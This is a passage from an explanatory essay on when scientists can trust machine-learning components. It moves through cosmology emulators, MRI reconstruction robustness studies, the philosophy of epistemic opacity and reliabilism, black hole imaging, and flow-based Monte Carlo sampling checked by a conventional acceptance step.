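The damage thus depends on whether a learned component's errors lean towards the expected answer. *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* in June 2026) provides some evidence that they can. The study's network takes a summary of a simulated universe and estimates the physical parameters behind it, which is the reverse of what an emulator does. But like an emulator, it is meant to reduce the number of computationally demanding simulations.

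The team first trained networks on up to 22,000 simulations of the standard cosmological model, in which neutrinos have no mass. They then continued training these networks on a much smaller set of simulations with massive neutrinos, and compared them with networks trained only on the smaller set. The input was either the power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clusters at each of 79 scales, or a "marked" version that is more sensitive to neutrino mass.

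With the ordinary power spectrum, pre-training cut the number of massive-neutrino simulations needed for a given overall accuracy by almost a factor of ten. With the marked power spectrum, pre-training still improved overall accuracy, but estimates of the neutrino mass and σ8, which measures how strongly matter clumps together, were worse than without pre-training. The loss was greatest when there were few massive-neutrino simulations to train on.

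During pre-training, only the standard parameters varied, so the network learned to associate small-scale differences in clustering with σ8 and the total amount of matter. Massive neutrinos suppress clustering at the same scales, so the second round of training had to undo part of that association. ScienceBlog's *To Find New Physics, an AI First Has to Forget the Old* (2026) reports that the confusion went away when the team removed the small scales from the data, which supports this explanation.

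The best remedy was to give the network spare outputs that went unused in the first round of training and were assigned to the new parameters in the second. These networks still lost accuracy on σ8 and neutrino mass with the marked spectrum. The worst approach was to freeze the pre-trained network and train a small new one on top of it. With the marked spectrum, this could reduce even the overall accuracy, because the frozen network was fitted too rigidly to the standard cosmology.

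ScienceBlog's description of the network as forcing new signals into familiar boxes goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which measured errors in parameter estimates and did not test whether a scientist would miss a discovery. The experiment also used a simple network and only simulated data. A conventional fit that assumed massless neutrinos would produce similar errors from the small-scale data, although its assumption would be written down for anyone to see. Still, the study shows how training mostly on the accepted theory can push errors towards that theory, which one-sided checking would leave uncorrected.

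### When flexibility is the cautious choice

Hogg and Villar still support some uses of learned models. In response to colleagues who think a scientist must understand every tool deeply, they point out that astronomers make extremely precise measurements with infrared detectors without knowing the detailed physics of the material. For nuisances, they even consider a very flexible model the cautious choice, because it can account for more of an apparent effect. The leading methods for removing the Milky Way's glow from maps of the cosmic microwave background are all learned, and experiments that use them have measured cosmological parameters to better than 1%.

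Their reasoning is easiest to follow for a signal with a known pattern and an unknown strength. Suppose a flexible nuisance model can imitate a share c of that pattern, measured by its squared size. If the scientist fits the signal and the nuisance together, with a simple linear model and even noise, the uncertainty in the signal's strength grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − c)

With c = 0.75, the uncertainty doubles, so a signal that would have been six standard deviations above the noise is only three above it. A rigid model would have kept the signal at six, but it might also have failed to remove instrument drift that looks like a signal.

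This caution applies to claims that an effect exists. If the scientist fits and subtracts the nuisance before looking for the signal, the same model also removes 75% of the signal. A report of no effect could then be the same mistake that would go unchecked in Experiment A. Hogg and Villar's argument also requires the nuisance model to be free to fit the data being analyzed. A network trained on last year's instrument and then frozen cannot adjust to this year's drift, and any drift it fails to remove could be mistaken for a discovery.

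## Why do scientists trust conventional processes more, and is the trust earned?

A written formula for removing instrument drift can also give wrong results, but scientists can often work out beforehand when it will. Physicists call a calculation a *controlled approximation* when they know which simplifications it makes and can estimate or bound the resulting error. According to 4gravitons, every calculation in particle physics is an approximation, but physicists keep track of their assumptions and how each one might fail.

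Physicists trust conventional processes more because they use predictions to test theories. They compare the predictions with collider data, and a mismatch may mean that the theory is wrong. If the prediction came from a network with millions of adjustable numbers, a mismatch could also mean that the network got the theory's prediction wrong.

### A series and a fitted curve

Gravity pulls a pendulum back towards its lowest point with a force proportional to sin x, where x is the angle from the vertical in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees). The sine equals an endless sum:

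sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + …

If a physicist keeps only the first two terms, the error is never larger than the first omitted term, x⁵/120, whatever the angle. The proof needs only the fact that the sine's derivatives all stay between −1 and 1.

A colleague who doesn't know the formula measures the force at angles of 0, 0.5 and 1 and draws a parabola through the three results, 1.076x − 0.235x². Between 0 and 1, both approximations stay within 0.01 of the right answer, so tests in that range give little reason to prefer either. At larger angles they differ a lot:

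| Angle x | True sin x | Two-term series | Largest possible error of the series | Fitted parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.008 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.14 | −1.50 | 2.03 | 1.12 |

At 3 radians the series is less accurate than the parabola, with an error of 1.64 compared with 0.97. But the physicist knew before trying either angle that the series would be within 0.27 of the sine at 2 radians, and that its answer at 3 would be worthless because the error there could be as large as 2, the full width of the sine's range. The colleague's parabola matched the sine equally well between 0 and 1, but the colleague had no error bound for larger angles.

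The physicist also knows that keeping the third term lowers the largest possible error at 2 radians from 0.27 to 0.025. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on the other errors, so scientists draw up an *error budget*, a list of every known source of error with an estimate of its size. An uncertainty of 0.02 in the angle adds at most 0.02 to the error. Measuring the angle more carefully would therefore be a waste of time with two terms, but might be worth doing with three. If a result is wrong by more than the budget allows, scientists can go through the list and check each step.

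A fitted curve can also have a guarantee if somebody knows enough about the quantity behind the measurements. Mathematicians know a great deal about the sine, and the same fact about derivatives shows that the parabola's error beyond 1 radian is at most x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)/6, which is 0.5 at 2 radians. Nobody knows as much about how the share of volunteers who answer "spiral" depends on the pixels of an image, so nobody has such a limit for Zoobot.

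### Where the understanding runs out

The error limit x⁵/120 applies to the sine, but a real pendulum may stop following the formula. If someone releases a weight on a string at 2 radians, which is above the horizontal, the string goes slack and the weight drops. The pendulum formula then doesn't apply, and adding more terms of the sine series doesn't help. A physicist can foresee this only by remembering that the formula assumes a taut string.

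An explanation can also be false and still predict well. In the comments on 4gravitons' *Machine Learning, Occam's Razor, and Fundamental Physics*, a reader describes a model in which the sun passes over the Earth by day and sleeps in an underworld at night. Someone who records sunrises and sunsets can use it to predict the longest day and when to plough. 4gravitons replies that the model fails once you ask what a person on the other side of the Earth would see. A believer in the underworld would have claimed to understand the process and could have stated its assumptions.

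The essay has a subtler example. Physicists often treat a theory as a series of corrections, each describing rarer ways for particles to interact. In a toy model called sine-Gordon theory, every correction adds new interactions, but when all the corrections are added together, no particles are created or destroyed. Somebody who stopped after a few corrections would never discover this. A theorem limits the size of the missing terms in the series for sine, but physicists often have to judge how large the missing terms in a theory of nature are likely to be.

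Much conventional software is also older than the project that runs it. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a whole number no larger than 32,767. The engineers had left out a safety check because the value could not get that high on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster and the value exceeded the limit. The code was explicit and had worked for years on Ariane 4, yet it failed on its first flight in new conditions. However, the inquiry board traced the fault to that one conversion in less than seven weeks, and tracing a fault to a network's weights would be much harder.

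Many conventional processes also contain constants that people tune until the output matches observations, which is training on a very small scale. Known equations don't guarantee good forecasts either. For example, ECMWF's raw physics-based ensemble missed many of the heat records of 2022. Measuring how much it helps in practice to understand a method requires putting conventional and learned methods through the same tests, as researchers have done for medical scans.

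### Images from incomplete scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner doesn't record pixels. It measures how strongly broad and fine patterns are present in the image, and a program *reconstructs* the image from those measurements. A full set can take several minutes, so hospitals speed up scans by taking only some of the measurements. The measurements y and the image x then satisfy

y = Ax + noise

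where A describes the scanner and y contains fewer numbers than x. Many different images therefore fit the same scan. In the smallest example, the image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum. If the sum is 10, the pixels could be 5 and 5 or 10 and 0, and the program needs a further assumption to choose between them.

The leading conventional method, *compressed sensing*, assumes that real images have short descriptions. It picks the image that makes

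‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖Hx‖₁

as small as possible. The first part is the mismatch with the scan. The second is a measure of how much it takes to describe the image with simple patterns called wavelets, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. As Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, explain, theory can limit the error of such methods to a constant times the noise, provided the image's description is short enough and the measurements are suitable. This makes compressed sensing a controlled approximation for images that meet the condition. A learned method has no such theorem behind it. Its builders train a network on pairs of full scans and thinned-out versions of them.

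### Three tests for six networks

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues ran three tests on six networks and compared them with conventional methods based on compressed sensing. Four of the networks reconstruct MRI scans, and the other two, Ell 50 and Med 50, reconstruct X-ray CT scans.

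For the first test, a program searched for a tiny change r to the image that would alter the network's output f as much as possible:

‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖ large while ‖r‖ is small

A change too small to see made Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, produce false features that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. In a test of AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans, researchers drew a small heart symbol on the image, and the symbol vanished from the reconstruction as the changes grew. The same changes did not affect the conventional reconstructions.

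The second test checked whether the networks preserve small but visible details. The team added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images to stand in for details such as a small tumour. Ell 50, which was trained only on images of ellipses, lost all of them, and a network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Deep MRI reproduced them clearly even though its training images contained no letters or card symbols, so a network can sometimes handle kinds of detail that were absent from its training images. Networks that did very well on one test tended to do very badly on the other.

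In the third test, the networks received more measurements than they had trained with. More measurements should improve an image, and they do with compressed sensing. Deep MRI was the only network that improved. One stayed the same, DAGAN and both CT networks got worse, and AUTOMAP accepts only a fixed number of measurements. On some scanners the operator can change this number for every scan, so a hospital might need a separate network for each setting.

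Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning "typically yields unstable methods" for image reconstruction. They had not measured how often such failures happen in ordinary use, which they said would take very large statistical tests. They also did not think instability alone should rule these methods out.

### The same attack on the conventional method

The first test favored the conventional method. The program searched for the change that would most damage each network, and the team then applied that change to the conventional method. Nobody had searched for the change that would most damage the conventional method.

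Genzel and colleagues compared more than 25 networks with total-variation minimization, a conventional method that favours images with few edges. In every setting, they found some networks that were at least as robust as the conventional method. They suspected that earlier networks were unstable because they had been trained on noise-free data, and they showed that adding random noise during training helps. Noise-free training data can't be the whole explanation, since Antun and colleagues list AUTOMAP's training data as noisy.

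Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four methods on scans with about a quarter of the usual measurements. Two were trained networks, the simple U-net and the stronger VarNet. The third was compressed sensing, and the fourth was ConvDecoder, a network that needs no training data because the program fits its weights to each scan separately. For ten knee images, the team searched for changes to the measurements that would damage each method's results, limiting the changes to 8% of the measurements' size. All four methods were vulnerable. Changes designed for U-net affected compressed sensing only mildly, much as Antun's team had found, but changes designed for compressed sensing damaged its results heavily and affected U-net only mildly. The search may miss the worst change, so Darestani and colleagues decline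 to say which method is the most robust.

They also tested three kinds of distribution shift. First, they prepared methods on one collection of knee scans and ran them on 18 scans from another. Second, they prepared methods on knees and ran them on brains, and vice versa, with 100 images of each. Third, they ran the methods on the 100 knee images, from a set of 995, on which a fifth method had done worst. Each time, all four methods lost a similar amount of accuracy, and the best one usually stayed the best. On 22 knee images with real injuries or disease, VarNet reproduced the abnormal spots most accurately, followed by U-net, ConvDecoder and then compressed sensing.

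A shift can hurt compressed sensing even though it has no training, because someone still has to choose λ, and the team had chosen it on the old images. Darestani and colleagues expect that a few images from the new setting may be enough to retune an untrained method, while a trained network might need a larger and more varied training set.

The three shifts are not equally good evidence. The second collection of knee scans has thinner slices, which make the images noisier, so any method would probably do worse on it, even with perfect tuning. The switch between knees and brains is more informative because it compares results on the same images from methods prepared on the right and the wrong body part. The second knee collection also had a different resolution, which degraded VarNet's results, so the team adjusted the data by hand before including it in the comparison. A hospital that skipped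 this step would have got much worse images than the published result suggests.

After these replies, it is hard to maintain that learned methods are unstable under tiny changes and conventional ones are not. But the third test's finding that a trained network can depend on exactly how the scanner takes its measurements still stands. Darestani's team used the same acceleration throughout and did not repeat that test, and VarNet's trouble with resolution is a similar fault.

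### Details the scan does not settle

Both kinds of method fail partly because a scanner can barely distinguish some images, which has nothing to do with training. Suppose two images differ by a small tumour, and call the size of that difference 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. If a method reconstructs both images to within 0.01, its two outputs must differ by at least 0.98. A change of 0.01 in the measurements, which noise could easily cause, is then enough to add or remove the tumour in the reconstruction. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) proves a general version of this, showing that any method can avoid the instability only by getting at least one of the two images wrong.

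Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to derive a minimum error in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. If two realistic images a distance D apart both fit a scan, any program's output must be at least D/2 from one of them. They also trained networks to enlarge shrunken pictures of handwritten digits, leaving 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, they found no invented strokes in the first 100 test pictures, and the networks reconstructed even the missing digits accurately. Invented strokes appeared when noise was added, and increased with the noise. In this test, unfamiliar inputs did little harm as long as the measurements determined the answer, though digits are far simpler than anatomy.

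When the measurements leave a gap, conventional assumptions can blur or weaken fine structures, as *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes, and a radiologist can often see that an image is blurred. A network may instead fill the gap with sharp, realistic detail. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) shows a U-net image, made from a third of the measurements, in which a groove on the brain's surface has disappeared and the folds around it are distorted. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces one image with an extra groove and another that has lost the signs of a torn knee cartilage, and presents an algorithm that provokes such errors in current methods. Antun and colleagues warned in 2020 that these artefacts can be hard to recognize as false, and this part of their criticism looks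 stronger now.

Iagaru and colleagues suggest a way to check a suspicious detail, such as a possible cyst. A program edits the image to remove the cyst, but keeps only the part of the edit that wouldn't change the scanner's measurements. If the result still looks like a real scan without a cyst, the measurements don't show whether the cyst exists. This works only if the user knows exactly how the scanner turns an image into measurements, so the check relies on a conventional understanding of the scanner.

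### Scans in hospitals

Clinical results are mostly good at moderate acceleration. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* reports on Deep Resolve, a commercial system from Siemens. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of image sets from 26 patients without knowing which came from the faster scan, and the faster scans maintained image quality. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that very high acceleration can create false lesions or make real ones disappear.

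Ratings of image quality can miss such errors. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost in which 95.7% of the accelerated sequences looked as good as the standard ones or better, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. Some of these, in the brain's temporal lobes, could have been mistaken for disease, although other images from the same examinations showed no lesions there. The evaluation compared fast scans with standard ones, so the artefacts may come from the missing measurements as well as from the network, and a conventional reconstruction of the same fast scans might have been worse.

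A better test is whether doctors still reach the right diagnosis. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, eight readers looked for significant cancers in 120 cases. Sixfold acceleration cut the scan from 3 to 9 minutes down to less than a minute and a half. Detection fell, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the study can't rule out a real loss.

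*Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* compared learned and conventional reconstruction on CT scans of possible stroke patients. Trainee radiologists had a higher AUC with the learned images (0.888 against 0.844), while experienced neuroradiologists had a lower one (0.857 against 0.911). No single reader's difference was significant, so the split between the two groups needs confirmation. The neuroradiologists may be used to how a stroke looks in conventional images, in which case the gap should close with practice. Or the learned images may lack faint signs that only neuroradiologists know how to use, in which case practice wouldn't help.

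## Is a record of success enough to trust a model nobody can inspect?

Doctors rely on scanners without following the calculations that turn measurements into an image, whether the software is conventional or learned. They trust a scanner largely because its images have usually proved right. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a record is enough when nobody can check the computation step by step.

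### What makes a computation opaque?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised the problem for computer simulations in 2004. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether to believe its result, and *essentially* opaque if human limits mean that person could never know them all. Zoobot, which classifies galaxies, has 22.5 million adjustable numbers. A person who used each number once, at one multiplication per second, would need about 260 days of nonstop work to classify one galaxy.

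Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide knowledge of a computation into access to every step and the ability to check them all in a finite time. A programmer who knows how a processor's circuits work can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but not of a large simulation. Julian Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering, because well-organized code makes errors easier to find. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering creates opacity too, since it deliberately hides the details of one layer of a program from people who work on another.

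Humphreys originally attributed the problem to speed. He wrote that the process would become transparent if a computer ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Slowing down a neural network would help much less, because the network spreads each feature of the input over many units, and each unit helps to represent many features. Someone could check every multiplication and still not know whether the network had relied on a galaxy's shape or its colour. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains that Humphreys later called this opacity *representational*.

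### The comparison with microscopes

Ian Hacking pointed out in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that biologists relied on microscopes long before Ernst Abbe explained in the 1870s how the instruments form an image. Perhaps scientists can likewise trust a network without understanding its weights.

But Hacking's case for microscopes includes more than a good record. In one of his examples, technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is invisible to the naked eye, and then see the letters they drew through a microscope. Microscopes that rely on different physics show the same grid, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the image were false.

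A lens bends light the same way whatever the specimen, so testing a microscope on a grid gives evidence about how it will show a cell. Nobody has a comparable reason to expect a network that classifies spiral galaxies correctly to classify colliding ones correctly too.

### The reliabilist position

Durán and Formanek defend *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a researcher has good reason to believe the result of a computation if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if the researcher can't follow every step. Durán and Formanek adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. After a good cup from a reliable machine, the next cup is more likely to be good than it is after a lucky cup from an unreliable one.

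Goldman's version does not require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that scientists who use a method to establish reliability must be able to give reasons for trusting that method. They list four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge rather weak because it can be idiosyncratic. Verification and validation are stronger, in their view, because they rest on mathematics. They admit they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

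This list was written for simulations and applies only partly to learned components. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations behind it. Zoobot has no equations for spiral arms, so its builders can check that the training software works as intended but not that the trained model has the right definition of a spiral.

Agreement between models can also be weaker evidence that they are right when they have all learned from the same source. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one that represents individual Italians and one that models travel between larger populations. Because the two represent people so differently, their agreement is some evidence that their results are right. The six designs of climate emulator that shared a water vapour error had all learned from one simulation, so their agreement was only weak evidence.

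### Which cases count?

A success rate always refers to some set of cases. Suppose a network classifies 99% of ordinary galaxies correctly but only 50% of colliding ones, and that 1% of galaxies are colliding. Its overall success rate is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 ≈ 98.5%

An astronomer deciding whether to believe the network about one colliding galaxy could use either the 98.5% rate or the 50% rate. The rate might be even lower for blurred images of colliding galaxies.

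A method's success rate can depend on how broadly the method is described, which philosophers call the *generality problem*. In the example on PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* page, someone's belief that they are looking at a computer can be described as coming from vision, from vision in good conditions, or from vision in good conditions at one particular place and time. The narrowest possible description covers a single case, so its success rate is 0% or 100%.

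In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons proposes identifying a process of human thought by its exact algorithm and the values of the psychological variables that affect it. A trained network fits this scheme well, because its algorithm is f(x; θ) with θ fixed. But the network then applies the same process to every galaxy, ordinary or colliding. Its success rate depends not only on that process but also on how often each kind of input should count, which the scheme doesn't specify.

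In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán prefers William Alston's definition of reliability, which says that a reliable instrument would usually give good results "over an appropriate range of cases", whether or not those cases have occurred yet. This is better than counting past successes, but the dispute over learned components is largely about which range is appropriate. A critic can accept that Zoobot is right about bright galaxies and still doubt that faint ones belong in the same range.

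Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite a case from cosmology. Researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, and it was accurate to about 10%. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations, IllustrisTNG, failed on galaxies from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Anyone who had tested it within only one set could have concluded that it was reliable for simulated galaxies in general.

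### The reliabilist reply

In later work, reliabilists put much less weight on test scores than the phrase "a record of success" suggests. Durán (2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*) looks for evidence of reliability in how well an algorithm performs technically, how well it implements scientific concepts and theories, and how well it survives debate, replication and testing by the wider community.

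Durán uses this scheme to reject a network whose builders claimed it could identify criminals from photographs of their faces. He argues that its test score of about 95% came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test databases, and that no concept of criminality or body of scientific knowledge supported it. So a leading reliabilist agrees with those who distrust such models that matching tested cases is not enough.

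Durán also uses the scheme to answer Humphreys's objection that one very serious error can destroy trust in a process even if it hardly changes the success rate. If a face-recognition system with an excellent record places an innocent person at a crime scene, Humphreys would no longer treat it as a source of knowledge. The Ariane 5 failure is another of Durán's examples.

Durán suggests rerunning the algorithm under similar conditions to find out whether such an error was random. If the error recurs, it is very probably systematic. A rerun can identify a temporary hardware fault. But a trained network normally gives the same output for the same image every time, so nearly all its errors would count as systematic, and the rerun would not reveal which other images it gets wrong.

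Durán handles systematic errors by calling a system reliable only under stated conditions. A face-recognition system may be reliable for uncovered faces but not for people in surgical masks, so its users should trust it only for uncovered faces. This sensible approach answers the generality problem whenever users know which conditions matter.

Opacity makes those conditions harder to state. Anyone can see that a mask hides most of a face, but the astronomers who didn't know their network relied on colour would have had no particular reason to write "only with the old camera" unless they suspected that colour mattered. Durán gives a similar example of a missing condition. A system that flags possible drug misuse wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, which nobody had considered when assessing the system's reliability.

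People can also overlook a condition that a conventional process depends on, as happened with Ariane 5. But the Ariane engineers could have found the limit by reading the code, whereas a network's weights contain no limit that anyone can read.

Scientists often know something about which conditions matter. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues that machine learning is never free of theory, and that its successes in science depend on theoretical choices about how to frame the problem, collect data, and design, train and evaluate the model. The questions put to Galaxy Zoo volunteers, for example, reflect decades of ideas about which features of galaxies are worth recording. This knowledge can suggest where a network is likely to fail, but it doesn't reveal which features the network has learned to use.

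*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also defines computational reliabilism fairly modestly. Under its definition, reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to use a result in action and further thought, and new evidence can overturn those reasons. A critic of learned components could accept this, because the four-line argument for distrust is only that agreement on tested cases is not enough by itself. The practical disagreement is therefore about how much other evidence supports a particular component.

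### Suggesting an idea and justifying it

Scientists can sometimes use an opaque model without having to trust it. Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that philosophers had been too pessimistic about such models because, as Andrews quotes him, they overlooked how scientists use them. Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. An opaque model may suggest a hypothesis that scientists then establish by other means, so the evidence for the hypothesis doesn't depend on how the model found it.

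Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope. In their account, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these classifications to train a network. The network then proposed 2,487 further trails, of which the scientists confirmed 1,701. Nearly a third of its proposals failed the check, but this did little harm because experts decided which ones to accept.

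Doboszewski and Elder use the example to argue that an opaque classifier can be reliable. The example is stronger evidence that the network and experts together were reliable. The confirmations also don't measure how many trails the network missed, which would matter to anyone using the catalogue to count asteroids.

Many learned components instead produce results that scientists use as evidence. Astronomers calculate the share of galaxies that are spirals from Zoobot's labels, and cosmologists put an emulator's output straight into a measurement. Duede's distinction helps these scientists much less than it helps those who search for lenses or drug candidates.

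### Which scientific goals does opacity harm?

Ratti argues that opacity harms only some goals, even in justification. In his account, scientists have *epistemic control* over a tool when they can establish that its behaviour meets the standards of their field and can follow how it reaches its results. Both are matters of degree.

Ratti's example is cancer genomics. Biologists who want to explain a cancer look for a mechanism, a set of parts whose organization and activities produce the disease. Networks with more features tend to predict better, but their parts are harder to relate to genes and processes in the cell. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into molecular types don't need that relation. They can compare the groups with clinical and laboratory measurements, so Ratti thinks they keep enough control.

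This is convincing for tumours that resemble the ones with measurements. For unusual tumours, biologists have the same problem as Zoobot's users with faint galaxies. Ratti himself gives shortcuts as an example of lost control, and a shortcut can damage a classification as much as an explanation. He also warns that the tool can change scientists' aims. If networks are good at classification and poor at explanation, biologists who adopt them may stop seeking explanations they would otherwise have wanted.

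Researchers often try to explain a network after it has been trained, for instance by measuring how much each input affects its output. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, expect three main benefits from making models understandable. Scientists could check that a model relies on meaningful patterns rather than faults in the data, find and correct the causes of its errors, and learn new concepts about nature from it.

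Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that explaining an opaque model after the fact cannot by itself provide new knowledge about nature. Comparing the model's predictions with the real phenomenon shows whether they are right. Comparing the explanation with the model shows whether the explanation describes the model correctly. Even if both match perfectly, the model may reach its predictions through a different process from the one that produces the phenomenon.

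A simple case makes this clear. A worker lays balls in a triangle, one in the first row, two in the second, and so on. After n rows there are

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

balls. A model that computes the right-hand side will always predict the total correctly, and a faithful explanation will report that it multiplies two numbers and halves the result. But the worker never multiplied or halved anything. To find out how the triangle was made, someone has to watch the worker or find other evidence.

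Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis about the phenomenon, provided scientists test that hypothesis against theory or experiment. Their argument also does little to undermine the other two benefits. To discover that a skin cancer network relies on surgical ink, doctors need a true description of the network, not of cancer. But they would have to be sure the description is faithful. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Doboszewski and Elder cite, warns that many explanations are second models that imitate the original's outputs, and so describe only one way the original might work.

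### Opaque simulations of a black hole

Doboszewski and Elder apply these ideas to the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), which links radio telescopes around the world into a virtual instrument about the size of the Earth. It takes so few measurements that very different images fit the same data, as with an accelerated MRI scan. The EHT collaboration has published images of two black holes, M87* in another galaxy and Sagittarius A* at the centre of the Milky Way. It reconstructed each image with several methods and trusted the features on which the methods agreed. The results strongly favoured a ring, but the bright spots on it moved when the team changed the method or its settings, so the team treated the spots as artefacts.

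Astronomers infer physical properties from these images by comparing them with simulations of hot, magnetized gas around a black hole. These simulations are conventional, built from known equations. For Sagittarius A*, the EHT team tested simulations against 11 observational constraints, and none of the standard ones satisfied all 11. When the team set aside the two constraints on how much the source varies, two models passed the other nine in all the simulation software the team used. Six models with less standard assumptions passed all 11 at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran the simulations for longer.

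The team could not tell what had gone wrong. The simulations might leave out some physics, one of the observations might be wrong or misapplied, or the computation might not be accurate enough. Doboszewski and Elder therefore call the simulations opaque. They use the word in the philosopher Eric Winsberg's sense, meaning that scientists do not fully understand why a model succeeds or fails. They see no such problem with M87*, for which a clear group of simulations matches the observations.

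Having the equations has clearly not been enough to explain why the Event Horizon Telescope models fail, though the failures may reflect only ordinary ignorance about a difficult object. Scientists can still list the likely missing ingredients, such as the cooling of electrons or a different magnetic field, and try them one at a time, whereas nobody can draw up a comparable list from a network's weights. The scientists also know that many models of one type would fit if the predicted variability were 30% lower.

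Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can rely on an opaque method if its training data include a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, its users keep track of possible biases, and they have tested it in a domain that other methods have already explored. In a new domain, its results must also agree with those of independent methods. Under these conditions, neural networks could help the Event Horizon Telescope monitor the two black holes it has imaged, at resolutions other methods have already explored. This would be useful because the analysis is slow. For example, the images of M87* from 2021 data appeared only in 2025.

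The conditions rule out more ambitious uses. PRIMO, a learned method that is not a neural network, extracted common patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and used them to fill the gaps in the M87* data. The resulting image was about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the extra detail, because no independent method can check structure finer than the telescope can resolve. PRIMO's training also assumed a black hole mass that came partly from the EHT's earlier analysis of the same data, so its agreement with the earlier results is not fully independent. However, PRIMO could still reconstruct simulated black holes after training on random blobs, which suggests that its results do not depend entirely on the simulations.

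Training on simulations is a greater concern for Sagittarius A*, because no simulation fits all the observations. Astronomers have begun to use neural networks to estimate the physical properties of black holes directly from EHT data. In 2025, Janssen and colleagues published results from one such system, Zingularity, for the 2017 observations. A network that learns only from simulations can return a value for a black hole's spin even if every simulation leaves out something important. Its error bar could account for noise and for differences between the simulations, but not for an omission they all share. To detect such an omission, astronomers would need an estimate that does not rely on the simulations.

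## How can a conventional process check a learned component?

Astronomers who use a network to estimate a black hole's spin need a check that doesn't come from the network's own training data. Scientists in several other fields have built a check into the calculation itself. The learned component does most of the computation and a conventional process then corrects the result, so a poor component wastes computing time but doesn't have to distort the answer. Most of the mathematics behind this correction is older than machine learning, and its guarantees depend on conditions that are easy to overlook.

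### Propose and verify

Protons consist of quarks bound by the strong force, which physicists describe with a theory called quantum chromodynamics (QCD). To calculate with it, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, or lattice. A *configuration* φ specifies the fields everywhere on the grid, and the theory gives it the probability

p(φ) = e^(−S(φ)) / Z

Here S, the action, is a formula that a computer can evaluate for any configuration, and Z is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists predict quantities such as the proton's mass by averaging over many configurations drawn with these probabilities.

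Drawing the configurations is the hard part, because the standard method, Hybrid Monte Carlo, produces each one by modifying the previous one. As physicists make the grid finer, configurations stay similar over more steps, and the computation needed to produce a substantially different one rises steeply.

Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan (2019), in *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*, instead trained a network to generate whole configurations from random numbers. The network does this through a series of reversible steps, so a program can also calculate the probability q(φ) with which it produces any given configuration. The program then accepts each new proposal with probability

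A = min( 1, [q(old) / p(old)] × [p(new) / q(new)] )

If it rejects the proposal, it counts the old configuration once more. The unknown Z appears in both p(old) and p(new), so it cancels.

Suppose a theory has only two states, with true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a poor network proposes each state half the time. From the common state, the program accepts a move to the rarer one with probability (0.5/0.8) × (0.2/0.5) = 0.25. For the reverse move the product is 4, so the program always accepts. If 80% of many such runs are in the common state and 20% are in the rarer one, then at each step 10% of all runs move to the rarer state (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25) and 10% move back (0.2 × 0.5 × 1). The shares therefore stay at 80% and 20%, whereas the network alone would give 50% and 50%.

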